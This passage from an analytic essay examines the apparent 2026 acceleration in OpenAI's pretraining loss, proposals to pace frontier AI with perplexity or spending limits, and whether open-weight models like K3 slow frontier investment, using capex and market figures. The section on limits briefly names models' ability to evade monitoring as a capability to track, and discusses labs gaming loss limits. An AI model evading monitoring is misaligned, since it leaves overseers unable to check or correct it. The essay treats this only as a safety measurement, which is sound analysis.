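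Almost all of the second fall came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Higher spending could explain part of the change, but any estimate is rough because OpenAI did not publish the computation used to train each model. Raschka wished for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. In the staff discussion, someone recalls that each whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase, presumably in computation, so half a number would be about tenfold. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 0.034 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. METR's second line falls by about 0.12 between February and November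 2026. At the two earlier rates, a tenfold increase in training computation would account for roughly 30 to 70 percent of that fall.

Both figures are probably too high, because better methods also contributed to the earlier falls. If increased computation alone explained the whole 2026 fall, OpenAI would have had to increase it about 30-fold at the faster of the earlier rates and more than 2,000-fold at the slower one. Spending may well account for a large minority of the speed-up, but probably not all of it.

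In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation for the bend in METR's graph that doesn't require a sudden change in the pace of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, close to the time of the bend, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The company could then use computing power it already had for one or more larger runs. This explanation relies partly on guesses about which model is which, and gw presents it as the default explanation rather than established fact.

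If gw is right, annual spending can track annual progress very poorly. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, in the middle of that period. Some of that money presumably paid for experiments whose results reached a pretrained model only in 2026.

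Spending also produced progress that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of test results began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures at about the time that labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. It finds no speed-up in the fourth, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

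The pattern reversed in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend and two indices of overall capability did not. In a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the break in the loss trend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested on a small amount of text. Assessing whether spending tracked the frontier in these years requires choosing between loss and overall capability as the measure, because progress on the two sped up almost two years apart.

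### Choosing what to limit

The choice of measure matters if governments or companies set limits on AI. Employees of frontier AI companies, 1,324 in all, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who signed. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request did not specify what these tools should measure.

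In November Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, together with other measurements, as the measure. Labs would agree on common limits, and none would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that on 30 November Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure.

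If a lab finds a way to train twice as efficiently, it can build a much stronger model without exceeding a limit on money or chips. A limit on loss would still restrict the lab, because the stronger model would have a lower loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred limiting perplexity to limiting computation because efficiency gains seemed to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

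Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reproduces figures that show OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index.

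| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A limit on the cost of a training run could easily have had the same result, because GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, while the reasoning models got most of their advantage from a later training stage that was fairly cheap at first. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of this effect. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

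Kaplan's other two objections are about how labs would respond to a limit. They could change the training setup or the test format so that the reported loss made the model look weaker than it was. A cap on pretraining would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

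Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude but worry about subtler tricks. They also point out that labs under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit lapsed, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes a similar point about how labs would use the waiting time.

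Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think some delay is better than none and labs could add further limits later. Their worry about stored-up progress also applies to spending, since labs can keep accumulating whatever a rule doesn't limit. A lab that must stop buying chips can keep improving its methods, and one that moves its chips from research to customers can move them back.

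### The case for watching the money

But spending is visible earlier than any of the better measures. A model has no test scores until it exists, and only the lab knows its loss until it chooses to publish. A large data centre needs land, permits and a power supply long before anyone trains on it, and public companies report their capex every quarter. Epoch AI criticises computation as a measure, but notes that labs allocate roughly how much they will use before training begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it is comparable across companies. Loss levels are not comparable because each lab tests on its own code, though outsiders can still compare the slopes of two labs' loss curves.

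The most capable models have also needed very large amounts of computing, and Epoch expects them to stay at the top of the spending range. Efficiency gains don't remove that need, and some can't substitute for spending because they depend on large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many training improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In an invented example, dividing a model into experts, as K3 does, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that could afford only the small run would miss most of the gain and might not notice it.

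Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also links progress to spending. METR had attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year to AI. Tadepalli argued that as AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this growth reduces AI's share to less than half. If so, even the recent progress that seems least dependent on money relied on a growing budget.

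A capex forecast is most useful for ruling out some advances at the frontier over several years. A lab can have the chips and still produce a disappointing model, but if a training run in 2028 needs a data centre that nobody has started building, good methods may not make up for the lack of one. A deep and lasting fall in investment would be a serious sign that frontier progress was going to slow, and it would be visible long before any test result. The effect of a fall of a few percent in one year would be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary differences in how well labs spend their money.

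## Whether free models reduce investment in the frontier

The argument that a free model from Beijing could slow down a lab in San Francisco has five premises:

1. Customers use open-weight models in place of closed ones.
2. This substitution lowers the margins that closed labs earn.
3. Lower margins leave the labs less profit to reinvest, and investors value the labs less.
4. With less money, the labs carry out fewer or smaller training runs.
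5. The frontier then advances more slowly.

The two effects in the third premise come from Lambert's writing in Interconnects. Lambert has built open models and wants more of them, but he conceded there that Ball was right about the economics. He expected the two effects to delay the most transformative AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomed the delay because it would leave more time to deal with the problems new capabilities bring.

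cloudmagazin (2026) described a much larger effect, in which the incentive to invest billions in the next training run "evaporates". The five premises are compatible with either size. If each step passes on only part of the effect, a large loss of customers could end in a small loss of progress.

### How far open models replace closed ones

Much of the work companies give to AI doesn't need the best model. Axios lists routine coding, summarisation, data extraction and customer service as jobs for cheaper systems, and quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of business queries. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), both open and closed models can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and open models reach longer tasks about four months after closed ones. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, but its estimate of the gap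 is close to the other estimates.

The remaining 5 percent of queries would account for a larger share of spending, since they would include the longest and most expensive jobs. Even so, the best models may earn less than their reputation suggests. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) reports on a chart Kyle Chan posted on X, in which Fable accounted for 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If the chart is accurate, most of Anthropic's revenue came from models that open rivals could match more easily.

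Open models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson argued that K3's extra tokens cancel its price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol. Some other closed models cost much less per task than K3, so a customer who wants adequate work at a low price doesn't have to choose an open model. *Kimi*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, gives a cost per task of $0.94 for K3, $0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.31 for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

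Customers may also stay with a closed model because they like its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In July Thompson thought that users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rarely switched. By September he was less sure how well this protected the labs. He had built a harness, with difficulty, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him that Microsoft's own harness would rotate through several companies' models, including open-weight ones.

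Some customers switch from American models to K3 because its weights are open. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to* reports Ball's view that hardly anyone would pay for a Chinese model below the frontier. If he is right, a closed K3 would have taken few customers from American labs. But a bank that would never send its data to Beijing can run the open K3 on its own machines.

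### What substitution does to margins

Thompson thinks the cost of running models will decide who makes money if AI becomes a commodity, a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. The answers models give can be a commodity. If two models build the same simple app, the buyer has no reason to care which one did it. Tokens aren't a commodity, because models use different numbers of them for the same job.

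In a commodity market, all suppliers charge roughly the same price, and the most expensive supplier that buyers still need sets that price. In Thompson's example, buyers want 25 units at $20, and each of three suppliers can produce 10.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Margin per unit | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

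Supplier C covers its running costs but earns nothing to put towards its research or debts, so it eventually fails. None of the three can add its research costs to the price. A and B can pay for research only because their running costs are lower than C's.

Thompson believes that OpenAI and Anthropic are in A's position because they serve each level of capability for months before anyone else and use their best models to reduce the cost of serving it. He also thought that in July 2026 a shortage of computing power was keeping prices far above what they would be if supply met demand. Companies that host open models have to run them on the same scarce chips, which limits how far they can undercut the labs.

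These points affect the size and timing of the squeeze, but they don't rule it out. Suppose a fourth company downloads a free model and offers 15 units at a cost of $12 each. If buyers want 30 units at $15, they no longer need C, and B sets the price. A's total margin falls from $100 to $50, although A is still the cheapest supplier and sells as much as before. In *Edition 15*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) likewise argues that open-weight models can set the price in the real market without winning market share.

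The newcomer would have hurt A just as much if it had run a closed model, so only the price pressure that open weights add beyond existing competition supports Ball's claim. Open weights probably add some, because a host can enter the market without paying for a training run.

### More usage, less income

Lower prices also attract customers, and the essayist Rohit Krishnan argued that growth in the market could make up for thinner margins. He expressed demand with a formula:

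Q = αC^η − βP

Q is usage, C is capability and P is price. The constants α and η determine how much usage grows as models improve, and β is how much usage falls for each $1 increase in price. In an invented example, αC^η is 200, β is 10, and each unit costs the seller $4 to produce. A seller's margin income is its margin per unit multiplied by the units it sells.

| Price | Usage | Margin per unit | Margin income |
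|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 80 | $8 | $640 |
| $10 | 100 | $6 | $600 |
| $8 | 120 | $4 | $480 |
| $5 | 150 | $1 | $150 |

When competition pushes the price from $10 to $5, usage rises by half, but the income available for the next training run falls by three quarters. A small price cut near the top of the table reduces that income only slightly, but each further dollar off reduces it more as the price approaches the unit cost.

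For growth to restore the $600 at a price of $5, usage has to reach 600, which means αC^η must rise from 200 to 650. Models would have to become about 1.8 times as capable if η is 2, 3.25 times if η is 1, and more than ten times if η is 0.5. Krishnan's reply is therefore stronger the more sharply demand responds to better models.

Cheaper production would also help. If the unit cost fell from $4 to $1, a price of $5 would bring in $600 of margin income without any improvement in capability. But if rivals can copy the cheaper method, the price will fall too. The example also favors the lab because it assumes the lab keeps every customer. If hosts of open models serve 50 of the 150 units, the lab's margin income at the original $4 cost is $100.

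The money the lab loses goes mostly to its customers. They pay $5 less for each of the 100 units they were already buying, which saves them $500. The buyers of the extra 50 units gain another $125, because many of them would have paid more than $5. Customers gain $625 in all, and the lab loses $450.

Many of those customers are themselves AI businesses. Alderson's *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)* gives the example of coding tools such as Cursor, which resold frontier models at little or no profit and can now earn a real margin with cheap ones. Companies that host open models gain too. Wing reports that the valuation of one host, Fireworks, rose from $4 billion to $17.5 billion in seven months. In another Interconnects essay, Lambert expects open models to produce more value overall than closed ones, with the revenue shared among many companies.

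Some of this money may return to AI research. A coding company might train its own model, and a chip maker might design faster chips that would make later training runs cheaper. But a frontier run is a single, very large purchase, and a thousand firms with slightly higher profits will not make it unless a lab, a government or a group of investors collects the money.

### Profits now and profits later

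In the June essay that Willison excerpted, Ball wrote that labs recoup "a significant fraction" of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition emerges and margins shrink. He was complaining about government delays, which shorten that period by postponing the release. An open model that catches up sooner also shortens it, because competition arrives earlier.

GPT-5's finances suggest that OpenAI already had too little time to earn back its spending on a new model. GPT-5 was the company's flagship from August to December 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in $6 billion in those four months and spent $4 billion on computing for customers, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At the same rate of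 profit, it would have needed ten months to earn that back.

The comparison is rough, because some earlier research helped GPT-5 and research for GPT-5 will also help later models. But much of the competition that shortened GPT-5's lead came from a closed model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had arguably overtaken it within three months. The lead would have been short even without any open-weight rival.

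If gross profits did not cover even the research already done, investors must have been paying for much of the next model. Anthropic's finances were stronger by the third quarter of 2026. Patience reports that the company told prospective investors it had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent on revenue of $16.8 billion, a surplus of about $1.8 billion for the quarter. It was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Lambert's second effect, on what investors will pay, therefore probably matters more than his first.

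Investors in a young company pay mainly for profits they expect many years later. They call the value of profits beyond their detailed forecasts terminal value. A lab's valuation can therefore fall before it loses any customers. If investors come to believe that free models will halve the lab's long-run margin, they will value it at half as much unless they also expect twice the revenue.

Investors may well expect revenue from frontier models even when free ones are available. Sevilla and colleagues argue that if AI systems come to do most economically valuable work, revenue could far exceed development costs, even with thin margins and short-lived models. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, objected to Ball on similar grounds, arguing that demand for capital spending grows as AI becomes more capable, whoever supplies that capability. A strong free model might convince investors that AI in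 general is worth more.

Open labs can raise some of that money themselves. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mowshowitz. But Lambert notes that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less than American ones, so they are unlikely to replace a large loss of American investment soon.

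### Hardware for users and hardware for training

Even if Jang is right about total capex, spending may shift from training to inference. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that cheaper tokens may raise demand for inference hardware while lowering the return on training hardware. In the invented example, at a price of $5, sellers need 50% more machines to serve their users but have a quarter of the income to put towards a training run. Total capex could therefore rise while frontier training shrinks.

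This makes Ball's claim about capex harder to refute with figures for total spending. It also means the worry behind the claim could be justified even if the claim as he wrote it is false, because open weights might increase capex and still slow the frontier. Achiam's two categories overlap, because a lab that buys more accelerators than its customers need can use the spare ones for research.

There is a reason to expect spending on the two to grow together. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can often use about ten times less computation per answer, with no loss of performance, if it uses somewhat more than ten times as much in training. The reverse trade is possible too. Ignoring the "somewhat more", training computation T multiplied by computation per answer is a constant, K. The total computation needed to train the model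 and produce N answers is then:

T + NK/T

The total computation for training and inference is lowest when T = √(NK). Inference also takes √(NK) at that point, so the two use equal amounts. If customers want four times as many answers, the best amount of training computation doubles.

But the formula holds performance fixed, so the extra training makes answers cheaper without making the model more capable. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives an argument that does apply to the frontier. A developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, which justifies spending far more on training than a single copy would. An improvement to the model is worth more when people use more copies.

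Both arguments work best when one company pays for training and collects the revenue from use. Moonshot paid to train K3, but many other companies serve it. If Moonshot spent more on training to make K3 cheaper to run, those hosts would keep most of the savings on their own traffic, though Moonshot could charge the larger ones under its licence. Closed labs collect the revenue on all their traffic, but they lose both revenue and data when traffic moves to the hosts. Thompson notes that whoever runs a model collects data from its use, which helps to improve the next one.

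Thompson nevertheless expects the labs to do well. He thinks the inference market will grow much faster than training costs, which he also expects to keep soaring. If so, labs could accept a lower price per unit of inference and still pay for larger training runs. Like Krishnan's view, his depends on demand growing fast enough.

### From smaller budgets to slower progress

The X writer bayes raised a different objection, that there are limits to how fast anyone can spend capital. A data centre needs chips and a power connection, and more money can't always get them sooner. If investors offer a lab $100 billion but it can use only $80 billion this year, it loses nothing when they withdraw $15 billion. The shortage of computing power that Thompson described suggests that such limits mattered in mid-2026.

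When accelerators are scarce, free models can also reduce training at a lab whose budget hasn't changed. Companies that host these models bid for the same accelerators as the lab, so a surge in cheap usage can raise the price of renting them. Over several years, suppliers can build more accelerators, and the amount of money available matters more again.

Labs with far less computing have stayed surprisingly close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But Lambert thinks catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, so the smaller labs' success at keeping up doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic could keep advancing the frontier on a tenth of their budgets.

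Open models might also overtake closed ones. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, and frontier progress would then depend partly on how open labs pay for training. But open models will probably improve more slowly as the gap narrows, because there will be less left to copy.

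The pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes guessed that open weights slow frontier progress only modestly. This is plausible because research computing has diminishing returns, although a lab that has to cut staff as well as computing would slow down more.

### What economists know about competition and innovation

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition helps or harms innovation. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some power over prices had done much to drive technical progress. In his view, temporary monopoly profits reward a successful innovator and help pay for the next innovation. Lambert's two effects fit this view closely, since free models reduce both the money available for research and the expected reward for it.

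Free models may instead increase investment in the frontier, by an argument Kenneth Arrow made in his 1962 paper *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A monopolist that invents something better partly replaces profits it was already earning, so it gains less from the invention than a competitive firm would. For example, suppose a lab makes a profit of $6 billion a year from its current model and could make $8 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $2 billion a year. If a free rival cut the current model's profit to $1.5 billion, and the better model would still earn $8 billion, the gain would rise to $6.5 billion, giving the lab a much stronger reason to develop the better model.

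This depends on the better model staying ahead long enough to earn the money. If a free copy appears so quickly that the better model earns only $2.5 billion, the lab gains $1 billion, less than it stood to gain before the free rival arrived. Arrow's comparison assumed that an inventor could stop others from copying. The same paper also argued that private firms invest too little in research, partly because they can't capture the full value of what they learn, and a Schumpeterian would agree. Arrow's work therefore supports Ball if open models catch up quickly and his critics if they don't.

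Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues combined the two effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They studied British industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

Their explanation depends on how evenly matched the firms in an industry are. When two firms are level, competition reduces the profit from staying level, so each tries harder to get ahead. When one firm is behind, stronger competition reduces what it can earn by catching up, so it tries less hard. As competition increases, more industries end up with one firm behind, and the discouraging effect eventually outweighs the encouraging one.

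In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, which favours the encouraging effect, while weaker American labs fit the discouraging one. Thompson observed that demand was concentrated on the two leaders and that SpaceXAI and Meta were selling computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic could still use that capacity for frontier work.

The British results can't show where AI is on the curve. Aghion and colleagues counted patents across whole industries, most of which spent far less than $5 billion on research every four months. The lagging firms in those industries also hoped to profit from catching up, and did not give their results away. The curve also doesn't hold everywhere. In a 2013 study of American manufacturers, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation.

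Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, asked whether open models that rapidly copy closed ones will slow innovation, and answered that competition tends to speed it up. He pointed out that OpenAI had halved its inference costs, that Moonshot had shipped a new design, and that Fable's large lead had the whole industry working harder to catch up. The first two examples are mainly efficiency gains. In the third, a closed model's lead spurred its rivals, which is just as consistent with Schumpeter's view.

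### Which premises hold

The soundest premise is that substitution lowers margins. It follows from ordinary price competition once computing is no longer scarce, and Thompson's own example supports it. The premise that a lab worth less to investors can raise less money on the same terms is also sound. The rest of the argument depends on empirical questions about how many customers will switch, how much the market will grow, how investors will respond and how much progress a lost dollar would have bought.

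The investors' response could matter more than anything else. Suppose the labs' margin income pays for a quarter of capability research, investors pay for the rest, and free models reduce the margin income by 40 percent. If investors also give 10 percent less, the research budget falls by 17.5 percent. If progress is proportional to the square root of research spending, it slows by about 9 percent. It slows by 5 percent if investors don't react, and by 28 percent if they withdraw half their money. These figures are invented too, but the 5 and 9 percent slowdowns are close to what Teortaxes guessed, and only something like an investor panic would justify the word "evaporates".

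## What happened to investment after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Twice in eighteen months, a Chinese company announced a strong open-weight model and American chip shares fell. Both times, the large cloud companies then spent far more than before. Releasing such a model clearly doesn't make investment collapse. Ball's revised claim, that open weights slow capital spending at the margin, is much harder to test with the same figures.

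### DeepSeek R1

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights in January 2025. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, fell 17 percent. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the loss at $593 billion, a one-day record for any company. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI lost a combined total of more than $1 trillion.

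Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that those investors feared more efficient computing would reduce demand for AI infrastructure. An efficient closed model could have caused the same alarm. Ball's concern is slightly different because it is about the labs' margins, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that could fall.

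Spending kept rising after R1. Capital expenditure at Alphabet, Google's parent company, was $52.5 billion in 2024. PYMNTS's *Pichai* reports that Alphabet forecast $75 billion for 2025 early that year and raised the forecast to $85 billion in the summer. The increase is better evidence of this than the original forecast, because Alphabet had had about six months to consider R1 by then.

The other large cloud companies did much the same. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion in 2024. The growth rate Wing gives for 2026 implies that they spent roughly $410 billion in 2025. If both are right, capex rose by more than 60 percent in the year that began with R1.

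### The sell-off after Kimi K3

The figure most often linked to K3 is a loss of about $470 billion in US AI shares over three days. Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026) reports it without listing the companies or explaining the method, and Sina's *Kimi K3发布让华尔街蒸发3.2万亿元！硅谷惊叹中国AI崛起速度* (2026) repeats it. Huxiu places the three days in the week of the launch, but Moonshot announced K3 on a Thursday, leaving at most two days of US trading that week, so at least one day of the reported losses must have had another cause.

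The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, is a clearer measure. Financial News (2026) reports that it fell 4.3 percent on 16 July and 1.6 percent on 17 July, or 5.8 percent over the two days. It lost almost 10 percent over the week, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) reports that it closed on Friday 20 percent below its recent peak. These figures imply that the index was already about 15 percent below its peak before K3 appeared. Nvidia fell 2.2 percent that Friday, compared with 17 percent on its worst day after R1.

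K3 can't account for all of the two-day fall either. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* also lists the Iran war, fears about interest rates, and weak results from Netflix and the chip manufacturer TSMC. 卜 reports in *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻* that TSMC's quarterly profit had actually risen 77 percent, but that the company also announced a larger capital budget than expected, which added to doubts about AI spending. Rich Privorotsky, a partner at Goldman Sachs, called the fall a "deleveraging event", in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell them to reduce their debts.

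Chip shares are a poor test of Ball's argument, because a free model still needs chips. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* reports that by the following week some analysts had backed away from comparing K3 to DeepSeek, because a model of K3's size takes so much computing to run. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted by Ji and Pedone, put the price of suitable Nvidia hardware at $4 million to $6 million a rack.

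The fall in valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic is more relevant, because K3 threatens their margins. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) cites Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, who said that $314 billion had come off those estimates. Still, a lower valuation may make raising money only slightly more expensive for a large lab. If investors value a lab at $1 trillion before it sells $50 billion of new shares, the buyers get 4.8 percent of the company. At a valuation of $850 billion, they get 5.6 percent for the same money. The existing owners would dislike the extra dilution, but they probably wouldn't cancel a training run because of it.

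### Capex in the second half of 2026

On 22 July, six days after the launch of K3, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The increase shows little more than that K3 didn't cause an immediate cut in spending plans, since a company of that size doesn't rework its annual budget in six days. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company was still "in a supply-constrained environment" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

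By the end of October, the companies had had three months to reconsider their plans for 2026. Fitzgerald's compilation shows how those plans changed, and the last column gives their third-quarter spending.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October | Spent, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
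| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn | about $210bn |

Third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Only Microsoft made a cut, which it blamed on other firms delivering capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach $1 trillion.

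Paying for this has become harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash they generate minus their capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it had already announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June, before K3.

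Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on 29 October, wiping out $500 billion in market value, more than the whole sector is supposed to have lost in three days because of K3. Investors were worried about slow growth in search advertising and about who would pay for the data centres, and both worries could have arisen without an open model.

After R1, the cloud companies could pay for their plans with their own cash, whatever happened to their share prices. They now need to raise money by selling stock and notes, so an open model that frightens investors in 2027 could reduce capex even though R1 did not.

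### Nvidia's sales and OpenAI's plateau

On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure for a year earlier. About 93 percent came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The quarter ran roughly from August to October, almost entirely after Moonshot posted K3's weights, so K3 did not cause a quick fall in demand for accelerators.

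Nvidia records the same revenue whether a company buys chips to host K3 or a lab buys them to train K3's successor, so its revenue doesn't show how customers used them. Customers also order chips well ahead of delivery, so some of the revenue comes from orders they placed before July.

OpenAI's revenue is more relevant, and at first sight it supports Ball. It levelled off in the autumn but did not collapse. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this figure had been adjusted to include partners' sales in full.

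The timing of OpenAI's revenue plateau doesn't fit K3's release very well. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter, or $40 billion a year on average. If the annual rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September, OpenAI was still growing quickly during K3's first ten weeks. The plateau came later, when OpenAI also faced strong closed competitors such as Anthropic. Some of its customers may have moved to open models and others to Anthropic, and we can't distinguish the two from total revenue.

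OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, so flat revenue affects its training mainly through how investors interpret it.

### Why rising capex doesn't refute Ball

Total capex in 2026 can't show whether open-weight models deterred investment, because nobody can observe what the four companies would have spent without them. Suppose they would have spent $770 billion and actually spend $730 billion. Open models would then have deterred 5 percent of capex, the kind of effect Ball describes, in a year when capex rose by 78 percent. But they might just as easily have spent $700 billion without open models, which would mean that open models raised capex, because companies that run them need data centres too.

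The shortage of computing makes a small effect of open models on capex even harder to find. When a cloud company has a queue of customers, one who leaves for a cheaper model makes room for the next, and the company builds as much as its suppliers can deliver. Google Cloud's backlog of signed business stood at $514 billion in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). During the shortage, open models may deter no capex at all. The effect could appear once supply catches up and companies have to decide whether more customers are worth building for.

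Any fall in investment would appear slowly, because a company that decided tomorrow to cut back on AI would still spend years paying for chips and power it had already agreed to buy. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026.

Some of the increase in spending is inflation. Parekh (2026), in *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US import prices for computers, peripherals and chips rose 20 percent in the year to August. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. If the same share applies to all four companies and other costs didn't change, $730 billion in 2026 would buy what about $650 billion bought in 2025, and the real increase would be 59 percent instead of 78 percent.

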